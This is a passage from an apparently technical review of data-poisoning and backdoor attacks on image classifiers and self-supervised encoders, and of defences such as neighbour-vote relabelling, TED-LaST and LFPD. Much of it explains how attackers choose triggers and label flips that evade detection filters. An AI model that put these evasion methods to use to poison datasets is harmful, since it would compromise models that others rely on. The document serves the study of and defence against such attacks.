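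These results change little for a neighbour vote that uses the features of a model trained on the poisoned labels, because that vote was already failing. An Adap-Blend poison has more clean deer and fewer poisons among its neighbours, but the result of the vote is still "deer".

The attack seems unlikely to defeat a vote in features learned without labels. A truck mislabelled as a deer still looks like a truck, and its trigger is fainter than usual, so nothing in the attack's design moves its features towards those of deer. Most of the attacker's correctly labelled triggered images would pass the filter and serve as counterexamples. If the filter of Wang and colleagues missed its usual 3.2% of false labels, about five would remain, against 150 true ones. However, Qi and colleagues did not test such a vote, and the Hello Kitty trigger covers the whole image, so an encoder may learn it without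 labels.

### Poisoning the encoder's training

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, planted a backdoor in unlabelled training data. They took a 100-class subset of ImageNet, chose a target class, and pasted a 50×50 patch at random positions on half of that class's images (about 650, or 0.5% of the data). They trained encoders on this data and fitted a linear classifier on top, using a small set of clean, labelled images. They then pasted the patch on all 5,000 test images and counted how many images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class.

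With encoders trained on clean data, the average was about 20. After poisoning, it was 461 for MoCo v2 (about 9% of the images from other classes) and 1,442 for BYOL (about 29%). The results varied widely by target. With BYOL, the count was 289 for "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 for "gas mask".

This weakens the earlier argument that random cropping stops an encoder from learning a small trigger. Saha and colleagues suggest that when the patch survives in both copies of an image, it is the easiest feature to match because it looks nearly the same in each. They suggest the encoder then associates the patch with the target class, since it appears only with that class. When they tested this by letting the patch appear in only one of the two copies, the MoCo v2 count fell from 461 to 52.

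An attacker should therefore want a trigger that survives every crop. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, built one by strengthening two frequencies in an image's colour channels. This produces a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture. Their attack, CTRL, adds the pattern to images of the target class only. The table compares its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with that of a patch, with 1% of the images poisoned in each case:

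| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, fixed in a corner | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Patch, random position | 33.2 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| CTRL | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |

With ten classes, the corner patch does no better than chance. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attacker also kept the patch in one corner, so the defender's encoder probably learned little about it during training. CTRL's figures come from making the pattern twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned training data, and the 99% success rate in the paper's abstract requires making it five times as strong.

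Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Let $x$ be a photograph of a deer, $r$ the trigger and $x'$ the deer with the trigger, and suppose the encoder mixes their vectors in proportion:

$$\phi(x') = (1-\alpha)\,\phi(x) + \alpha\,\phi(r)$$

Self-supervised training makes two altered copies of $x'$ more similar. If a plus sign marks the second copy, their similarity is

$$\phi(x') \cdot \phi(x'^{+}) = (1-\alpha)^2\, \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x^+) + \alpha^2\, \phi(r)\cdot\phi(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[\phi(x)\cdot\phi(r^+) + \phi(r)\cdot\phi(x^+)\big]$$

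The bracketed term at the end grows when the trigger's vector moves towards the deer's, so training moves the two vectors closer together. The vector for a truck with the trigger is then part truck and part trigger, and the trigger part points towards the deer's vector.

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 but 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.9. A very faint trigger hardly affects the encoder, while a very strong one dominates the vector and moves triggered images away from the deer images. To check this, Li and colleagues took 1,000 triggered images and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each among altered copies of clean images. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of those neighbours in the target class rose from 0 to 100%, then fell back to 0. At the peak, a neighbour vote would assign every triggered image to the target class.

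The 2022 paper *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* similarly found that images with its trigger cluster with images of the target class in self-supervised features.

### When relabelling adds the poison

In experiments by Saha and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the victim builds the final classifier on the poisoned encoder. A defender who relabels uses the encoder only to find neighbours, then trains a new classifier from scratch. The attack success rates therefore don't carry over to relabelling, but the positions of triggered images in the encoder's feature space do.

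An attacker could exploit those positions with two sets of poisons. Deer images with the trigger, labelled "deer", would train the encoder to place triggered images near deer. Truck images with the trigger, also labelled "deer", would then fall among the deer, and the vote would leave their false labels unchanged.

The attacker might not need false labels. Suppose the triggered truck images are correctly labelled "truck", but nearly all their neighbours are deer. The vote would go against the true label with high confidence, and the method of Wang and colleagues would relabel the images "deer". The defender would then have turned harmless images into backdoor poisons, whereas a filter would only have deleted them.

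There would have to be far fewer triggered trucks than triggered deer, because the encoder learns a weaker association when the trigger appears with several classes. When Saha and colleagues put their patch on a random 5% of all images, accuracy on patched test images fell only from 46.6% to 41.7%.

Li and colleagues did not test CTRL against a neighbour vote, so their results don't show how well either version would work. They tested two filters from supervised learning. Activation clustering failed to identify the target class even when they gave it the labels. SCAn caught 28% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, compared with 97% of patched images in an ordinary supervised attack.

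### Whose encoder to trust

One precaution is to screen the images before training the encoder. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes PatchSearch, which finds and removes poisoned images from self-supervised training data. The paper also points out that most work on such poisoning measures later classification and includes little on how poisons rearrange clusters, which a neighbour vote depends on.

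A frozen public encoder such as DINOv2 avoids the problem because the defender's dataset cannot change it, but the defender has to trust whoever trained it. Saha and colleagues note that an attacker can train a model on poisoned data and publish the weights. Li and colleagues describe BadEncoder, an attack that plants a backdoor in a trained encoder before its release.

An honest publisher may also have trained its encoder on images nobody inspected. Saha and colleagues give the example of an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram pictures. Poisoning 0.5% of those would take five million images. Their attack had almost no effect at a rate of 0.05%, so an outsider would probably need to poison more than 500,000 images, if the effect depends on the share poisoned. The attacker would also have to poison the defender's dataset with the same trigger.

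A public encoder is also vulnerable without tampering, because the attacker can download it. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the attacker had to rely on a patch designed on one encoder working on another. An attacker facing DINOv2 could compute the exact vector of every poison and check its neighbours before submitting it. Dey and Islam got good results with DINOv2, but they did not test this risk because their attacker alters no images.

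A defender with some trusted images, even unlabelled ones, can try to clean a suspect encoder. Saha and colleagues used clean images to train a new encoder to reproduce the poisoned encoder's similarities between images. The clean images did not contain the trigger, so the new encoder was not trained to respond to it. With a clean quarter of the dataset, this method reduced the number of misclassified images from 1,683 to 38, while accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the dataset, accuracy fell to 32.1%.

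### Defences built for these attacks

Several newer defences target poisons that blend in with their target class. One of the defences below uses neighbours, but none of them relabels training images by a neighbour vote.

Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, look for triggered inputs after deployment. At each layer of the classifier, their method ranks a set of reference images by distance from the input and records the position of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. If $K_l$ is that position at layer $l$ and $w_l$ is a weight, the input is summarised by

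$$(w_1 K_1, \; w_2 K_2, \; \dots, \; w_N K_N)$$

A clean image of a deer should have another deer image close by at most layers. A truck image with the trigger that the model classifies as a deer may start far from any deer image and approach them only in later layers. The weights favour layers that separate the predicted class well. A detector fitted to clean images of that class then flags unusual sequences across layers. This requires 200 clean images per class, which the defender in most studies of the k-NN vote doesn't have.

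Mo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged inputs that are triggered with the share of triggered inputs that the method flags. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST scored 93.7 against Adap-Blend and 92.9 against Adap-Patch. An earlier version, TED, scored 69.4 and 79.3. Mo and colleagues also built harder attacks in which one trigger leads to different target classes, depending on the source class or the trigger's strength. The lowest score on any of these was 85.6.

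These scores come from tests in which half of the inputs contained a trigger. The Adap-Blend figures imply that the method flags about 6% of clean inputs. If only one input in 1,000 contained a trigger, the method would raise roughly 60 false alarms for every real detection. The harder attacks combine known poisoning tricks, and none optimises the trigger against the ranks that TED-LaST uses.

*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) searches the training set instead, and uses the attacker's correctly labelled images to help detect the poisoning. Those images share a trigger with the mislabelled ones, so small regions of the two should match. The method compares the areas around the ten sharpest corners in each image, and trains the classifier to give images with many matches similar features. This moves the poisons' features away from those of the target class's clean images. The defender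 then flags outliers relative to a small clean set and trains the model to unlearn them.

On CIFAR-10, LFPD found every poison from Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and TaCT, an older attack that also uses correctly labelled triggered images. It flagged at most 0.3% of clean images. The attack success rate fell from 84.4% to 4.8% for Adap-Blend, from 66.1% to 6.3% for Adap-Patch and from 86.4% to 0.1% for TaCT. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points.

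The detection rates are a best case, because Guo and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated poisons from clean images, which a defender couldn't do without already knowing which images were poisoned. For Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, they measured attack success with the weak training trigger, although both attacks are designed to use a stronger one after deployment. No attack in the study targeted LFPD itself. An obvious one to try would use a smooth trigger without corners, like the ripple that Jha and colleagues use.

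Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, reconstruct the trigger from the finished model and then train the model to ignore it. They report that none of six attacks evaded the method, including two whose triggers overlap with the features of the source class. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch were not among the six.

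## Choosing label flips that stay below the detection threshold

An attacker who controls only the labels can't add poisons or shift an image's vector, but can choose which labels to change. A truck labelled "deer" stands out when its 20 neighbours are all trucks, whereas a dog whose neighbours are cats can be labelled "cat" without looking odd. Plain FLIP doesn't account for this difference and picks the label changes that best imitate a conventional backdoor. Dey and Islam built a version that also checks the defender's score before changing a label, but they tested it only against filtering, not relabelling.

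### The selection problem

The attacker knows the encoder, the value of k, the scoring rule and the cut-off, and can run the defender's own scoring code on any label change (a flip) before making it. For each training image $i$, plain FLIP has already proposed a wrong label $y'_i$ and a score $F_i$ for how strongly it favours that label over the true one. Let $D(i, y'_i)$ be the detection score that the image would have under the new label, and let $\lambda$ be the highest detection score the attacker will accept. The attacker then looks for the set of images $S$ that solves

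$$\max_S \sum_{i \in S} F_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \# S = 1500, \quad D(i, y'_i) \le \lambda \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

The attacker can do this without a search. They exclude every image whose disagreement score would exceed the limit after relabelling, then take the 1,500 with the highest FLIP scores among the rest. Suppose one dog image has a FLIP score of 4 and would have a disagreement score of 0.9 if relabelled "cat", while for another the scores are 2.5 and 0.45. Under plain FLIP, the attacker would choose the first image. With a limit of 0.5, they have to take the second. With a limit of 1, every flip is allowed, so the result is the same as plain FLIP.

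Flips that lie close together lower one another's detection scores. Dey and Islam let the attacker exploit this by recomputing the scores with the chosen flips in place and repeating the selection, three times in all.

If fewer than 1,500 flips stay within the limit, the attacker has to use all of them. The FLIP scores then no longer affect which images the attacker relabels, and little of the original optimisation is left.

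### What the attacker doesn't optimise

For each image, the attacker either uses the new label FLIP proposes or keeps the original. If FLIP proposes "cat" for an image of a dog and that flip would exceed the detection threshold, the attacker keeps the "dog" label, even if "horse" would have stayed below the threshold.

The expert models, whose training FLIP imitates, are also fixed. Jha and colleagues optimise all the labels together, so if the limit rules out most of the best images, the remaining ones were not chosen to work on their own. A stronger attacker would repeat the optimisation, allowing only inconspicuous flips. Dey and Islam acknowledge both omissions and say their results therefore show the defence at its best.

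The selection may also miss groups of images that pass the filter only when their labels are flipped together. If 11 trucks are all among one another's 20 nearest neighbours and all become "deer", each has 10 neighbours with its new label and passes the filter, but a truck flipped on its own would score 1. A selection that starts from the clean labels and considers one image at a time would therefore reject all 11.

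Koh and colleagues had already tackled a harder version of the problem for linear classifiers, in which the attacker maximises the error of the model that the defender finally trains. This is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximate it. One of their methods first looks for "decoy" parameters, which give a high error on test data but a low one on training data, and then finds poisons that steer training towards them. Dey and Islam can solve their problem exactly because they replace the final model's behaviour with a sum of fixed scores, so the quality of their solution depends on how closely that sum matches the model's behaviour.

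The attacker is strong in one respect, because the expert models have the same ResNet-32 architecture as the victim. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Jha and colleagues found that the labels also worked well on a ResNet-18. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, found FLIP highly sensitive to a mismatch between the expert and victim networks.

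### The stealthy-flip pool

How much room the attacker has depends on how far the source and target classes overlap in the feature space. Dey and Islam measure this by counting the source-class images that could take the target label without exceeding the limit. For source class $a$ and target class $b$, the stealthy-flip pool is

$$\text{pool}(a \to b) = \#\left\{ i : y_i = a, \ \ 1 - \frac{\#\{j \in N(i) : y_j = b\}}{k} \le \lambda \right\}$$

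With k = 20 and a limit of 0.5, a dog belongs to the dog-to-cat pool if at least ten of its neighbours are cats. With a limit of 0.9, two cats are enough.

The calculation doesn't require running an attack or training a model, and it takes seconds once the features are stored. But it needs the clean labels, so a defender can't use it to screen a suspect dataset. Nobody has checked whether a pool computed from poisoned labels would be as informative.

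Dey and Islam computed the pool for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and trained models on four of them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of attack success over three training runs, after filtering with the trimmed prototype audit. The attack is plain FLIP, which reached at least 94% success on every pair without a defence.

| Pair | Pool, limit 0.5 | Pool, limit 0.7 | Pool, limit 0.9 | AUPRC | Attack success after filtering |
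|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.976 | 0.2 ± 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 143 | 402 | 0.789 | 24.6 ± 1.3% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 314 | 1,223 | 0.786 | 24.4 ± 2.7% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 527 | 1,164 | 0.727 | 24.3 ± 2.5% |

At a limit of 0.5, the pool is empty for the pair where the filter removed the backdoor and non-empty for the three where about a quarter of the attack's success survived. Pool size also predicts the order of the four AUPRC values, although two of them are nearly equal. It doesn't predict the attack success rates among those three pairs, which are within 0.3 points of one another even though the largest pool is 3.7 times the smallest.

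The evidence on pairs with an empty pool is thin. Of the 90 pairs, 29 have an empty pool, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of these, truck to deer, which may be easy for some other reason. The three pairs they tested with non-empty pools all rank in the top four, so nobody knows how the filter does on a pair with a pool of, say, ten.

The pool is also based on neighbours' votes, while the success rates in the table were measured with a filter that used prototypes. On truck to deer, where the pool is empty, the neighbour filter with the same k and cut-off still missed about 130 of plain FLIP's changed labels, even though the attacker wasn't trying to avoid the vote.

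This could happen in two ways. FLIP also relabels images other than trucks and uses labels other than "deer" (291 of its changes on this pair used other labels), and the pool ignores these changes. Flips can also shield one another, as the 11 trucks would. Dey and Islam acknowledge the shielding and call the pool a lower bound, but add that an empty pool stays empty. That is true if the attacker adds flips one at a time and each has to pass when it is made, but not if the attacker chooses a group of flips together.

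### Flips that the prototype audit misses

The prototype audit was the best filter against plain FLIP but did much worse against flips chosen to evade it. For the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam report that it caught 1.4% of these flips, while the neighbour audit caught 58.5% of the same flips. They also report that under one stealth limit, the attacker could place 579 flips against the prototype audit but only five against the neighbour audit.

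The percentages describe one set of flips, aimed at the prototype audit and then inspected by both audits, while the counts describe two separate attacks, each aimed at a different audit. If the percentages refer to the 579 flips, the prototype audit caught eight of them and the neighbour audit about 339. But the percentages would fit a set of 1,500 flips equally well, and the paper doesn't specify which set was used.

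The first percentage is unsurprisingly low. The attacker picked flips that score below a limit on the prototype audit, so that audit was bound to miss nearly all of them if its cut-off was close to the limit. The 58.5% is more informative because it shows that many flips that pass one audit are flagged by the other.

The counts are harder to interpret because Dey and Islam don't state the limit, and the two audits use different scales. Neighbour disagreement runs from 0 to 1. The prototype score is a difference between two similarities and is usually much smaller. On dog to cat, only three of the 50,000 training images score above 0.5, so a limit of 0.5 would hardly restrict an attacker facing the prototype audit.

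The limit that allowed only five flips was probably far below 0.5, since the pool at 0.5 holds 265 dogs. At 0.1, the strictest limit in Dey and Islam's experiments, a dog would need 18 cats among its 20 neighbours. If "the same limit" means the same number on both scales, part of the gap between 579 and five comes from the difference between the scales. A fair comparison would set each limit so that the two audits flag the same share of clean images. They fix the defender's false-alarm rate in this way, but don't say whether the attacker's limit follows from it.

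### Why a vote may be harder to evade

Dey and Islam suggest that a coarse count gives the attacker no smooth gradient to follow. That could matter to an attacker who adjusts pixels gradually, but theirs calculates every score and discards the images above the limit, which works just as well with 21 possible values as with thousands.

A likelier explanation is that the vote is a stricter test. A dog labelled "cat" passes the prototype audit if it is about as similar to the average cat as to the average dog. If those similarities are 0.60 and 0.62, its prototype score is 0.02, which is low enough to pass. But most points about equally far from the two averages may not be surrounded by cats. If 15 of the dog's 20 neighbours are dogs and five are cats, its disagreement score as a "cat" is 0.75, and the vote flags it.

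This would also explain why the prototype audit does better against plain FLIP. An average over thousands of images is a more stable reference than 20 neighbours, as long as the attacker isn't selecting images for which the average is wrong.

### The cost of staying hidden

Avoiding detection weakens the attack. On truck to deer, attack success fell from 99.9% without a limit to 1.7% at a limit of 0.9 and 0.2% at 0.5. The 99.9% matches the undefended rate, so the fall came from limiting the attacker's choice of flips, not from deletion. At 0.9, a truck needs only two deer among its neighbours to be eligible for flipping, but only eight trucks in the dataset have that many. On dog to cat, the attack weakened gradually as the limit tightened.

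Dey and Islam then had the attacker evade one of two audits while the defender filtered with either the same audit or the other, deleting 5% of the data each time. The table shows attack success on dog to cat. The top row gives the earlier results for plain FLIP, where the filters deleted slightly more (2,728 images instead of 2,500). The lower two rows give means and standard deviations over three training runs.

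| Audit the attacker evades | Neighbour filter | Prototype filter |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain FLIP) | 53.6% | 23.0–25.7% |
| Neighbour | 13.8 ± 0.8% | 15.8 ± 0.2% |
| Prototype | 22.2 ± 1.7% | 24.2 ± 0.4% |

Switching to the filter that the attacker didn't prepare for makes little difference. When the attacker evaded the neighbour filter, switching to the prototype filter made the result two points worse (p = 0.046). When the attacker evaded the prototype filter, switching to the neighbour filter made it two points better, but three runs are too few to establish that (p = 0.185). The neighbour filter's small lead in both cases may mean it is slightly better against hidden flips in general, or it may be chance.

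The top row shows the more important result, which is that plain FLIP succeeds against the neighbour filter almost four times as often as the attack designed to evade it. An attacker facing that filter would do better to use plain FLIP. Against the prototype filter, evasion brings no detectable gain in these runs. The hidden flips avoid deletion, but they are too few or too weak to make evasion worthwhile.

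According to Dey and Islam, deletion lowered success by only four or five points in these tests. Without any filter, the hidden attacks must therefore have succeeded less than 30% of the time, so most of the drop from plain FLIP's 94.7% came from the attacker's stealth limit.

This result shows most clearly how limited the attacker is. A limit of 1 reproduces plain FLIP, so an attacker who tried every limit and kept the best result after filtering could never do worse than the top row. The figures of 14% and 16% are therefore not evidence that a neighbour or prototype filter withstands an informed attacker. On these results, a defender should expect such an attacker to succeed at least 54% of the time against the neighbour filter and about a quarter of the time against the prototype filter, and better optimisation could raise both rates.

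Some of the attack's remaining success may not come from a backdoor. Labelling several hundred cat-like dogs as cats should make a model confuse dogs with cats even without a trigger. A model trained on clean labels already misclassifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, and the hidden flips probably raise that rate. Separating the two effects would require running the poisoned model on the test dogs without the trigger and counting how many it classifies as cats.

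### Does catching more flips stop helping?

In the same experiment, when the attacker evaded the prototype audit, the prototype filter caught 28.4% of the flips and the attack success rate was 24.2%. The neighbour filter caught 45.0%, and the success rate was 22.2%. Dey and Islam conclude that deletion saturates, meaning that beyond some point catching more poisons stops reducing attack success.

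The evidence for saturation is weak. If the undefended success rate was 28% and the floor was 6%, the flips accounted for 22 points. If each flip contributed equally, catching an extra 16.6% of them would then lower success by about 3.7 points. The observed difference was two points, but with three runs each, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about minus two to six points, which is consistent with both saturation and steady improvement.

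Saturation can't hold across the whole range, because a filter that caught every flip would leave no backdoor. A plateau in the middle is plausible if a minority of the flips cause most of the damage and both filters miss them. Deleting different subsets of the flips and retraining each time would test this.

The results for the three pairs with non-zero pools support the same conclusion, since their success rates after filtering were nearly identical even though detection was better on two of them. But the pairs also differ in other ways. If clean models confuse cars with trucks less often than dogs with cats, backdoors of different strength could produce equal success rates.

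### From filtering to relabelling

The pool also applies directly to relabelling, though Dey and Islam don't discuss this. Under the 2018 rule, a dog falsely labelled "cat" gets its true label back only if "dog" has at least a share η of the votes, which is impossible if more than 1 − η of its neighbours are cats. The size of the pool at a limit of η is therefore a rough count of the flips that would escape correction.

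For dog to cat, this leaves the attacker 265 dogs at η = 0.5, 527 at 0.7 and 1,164 at 0.9. A defender who raises η to protect unusual clean images therefore gives the attacker up to four times as many usable images. The counts are approximate because a few dogs at the exact limit would be corrected, and others would escape correction when a third class splits the vote. For truck to deer, even η = 0.9 leaves only about eight trucks. Wang and colleagues' combination of filtering and relabelling avoids most of this problem because it deletes a rejected image when the vote is too weak to relabel it.

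If 11 of the 20 neighbours of a dog image in the pool are labelled "cat", simple-majority relabelling makes it a "cat" whatever its original label. The defence would introduce this error even on clean data, so the attacker gains almost nothing by flipping the label. The flip affects only the image's vote on the labels of other images.

To get around saturation, Dey and Islam suggest relabelling, giving suspicious examples less weight, or using a loss that tolerates false labels. But relabelling acts on the same flagged images as deletion, so a flip that scores below the cut-off keeps its false label either way. Relabelling could still help by returning correctly labelled dogs to the region of feature space where the missed flips lie, whereas deletion leaves that region emptier. But it would also put false labels on the clean images that the vote wrongly flags, and there are many of those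 on dog to cat. The adaptive experiments can't show which effect is larger.

The adaptive tests also can't show whether the results carry over to other data, since they use the same single dataset, network and trigger as the non-adaptive tests. Testing this narrow is common. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of backdoor defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam have released their code, including the adaptive attacker, so others can try to strengthen the attacker. The release doesn't include the poisoned labels for dog to cat, the pair used for all of the adaptive retraining results above, and rebuilding them requires training the expert models again.

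### Choosing the trigger as well

FLIP starts from a given trigger and looks for labels that will teach it. Xu and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger too, which makes a label-only attack far more efficient. Their method, GCB, looks for a feature that some of the training images already have, such as a certain background colour. It works in three steps:

1. Train a generator that turns each image into one of two versions, together with a second network that learns to tell the versions apart. A third network pushes the generated images to look like real ones, and all three receive the true class, which encourages the generator to leave the class alone.
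2. Run the second network on the real training images outside the target class, find the ones that most resemble the first version, and change their labels to the target class.
3. After deployment, use the generator to turn any new image into the first version.

Xu and colleagues prove a simple bound for this attack. Let $\delta$ be the trained model's error rate on images like the relabelled ones, counting anything other than the target class as an error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance (a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two distributions differ) between those images and the generator's output. Then

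$$\text{attack success rate} \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon$$

The attack works if the model learns the changed labels and the generator imitates the relabelled images well. On CIFAR-10, changing 0.1% of the labels outside the target class, or 45 labels, gave an attack success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, changing the same share gave 45.9%. The attack takes more work after deployment than FLIP, because the generator has to redraw each image and be given its true class, whereas FLIP's attacker only adds a fixed pattern.

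If 45 flips are enough, a pool of 265 images could be large enough for the attack. But GCB doesn't choose images that lie near the target class, and because it uses the true class, it should avoid features that distinguish classes. A truck picked for its background would still have mostly trucks around it, so a neighbour vote might catch nearly all 45 flips. The vote might also fail if images with the same background lie close together, because the flipped images would then vote for each other's false labels. Xu and colleagues don't report testing a neighbour vote. They tried Confident Learning, which failed to isolate the poisons, and five training methods designed to tolerate false labels, none of which stopped the attack.

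They also tested the defence of Liu and colleagues, which relabels suspicious images and stamps them with a second trigger. With this defence, the attack success rate was still 70.2% for FLIP and 100% for GCB, with clean accuracies of 79.3% and 88.8% respectively. The defence was designed for poisons with a trigger in the image and depends on a separate detector to find them, so its failure doesn't show how well a neighbour vote in a frozen encoder's features would work. But it shows that a relabelling method that works against stamped images can fail when the attacker changes only labels.
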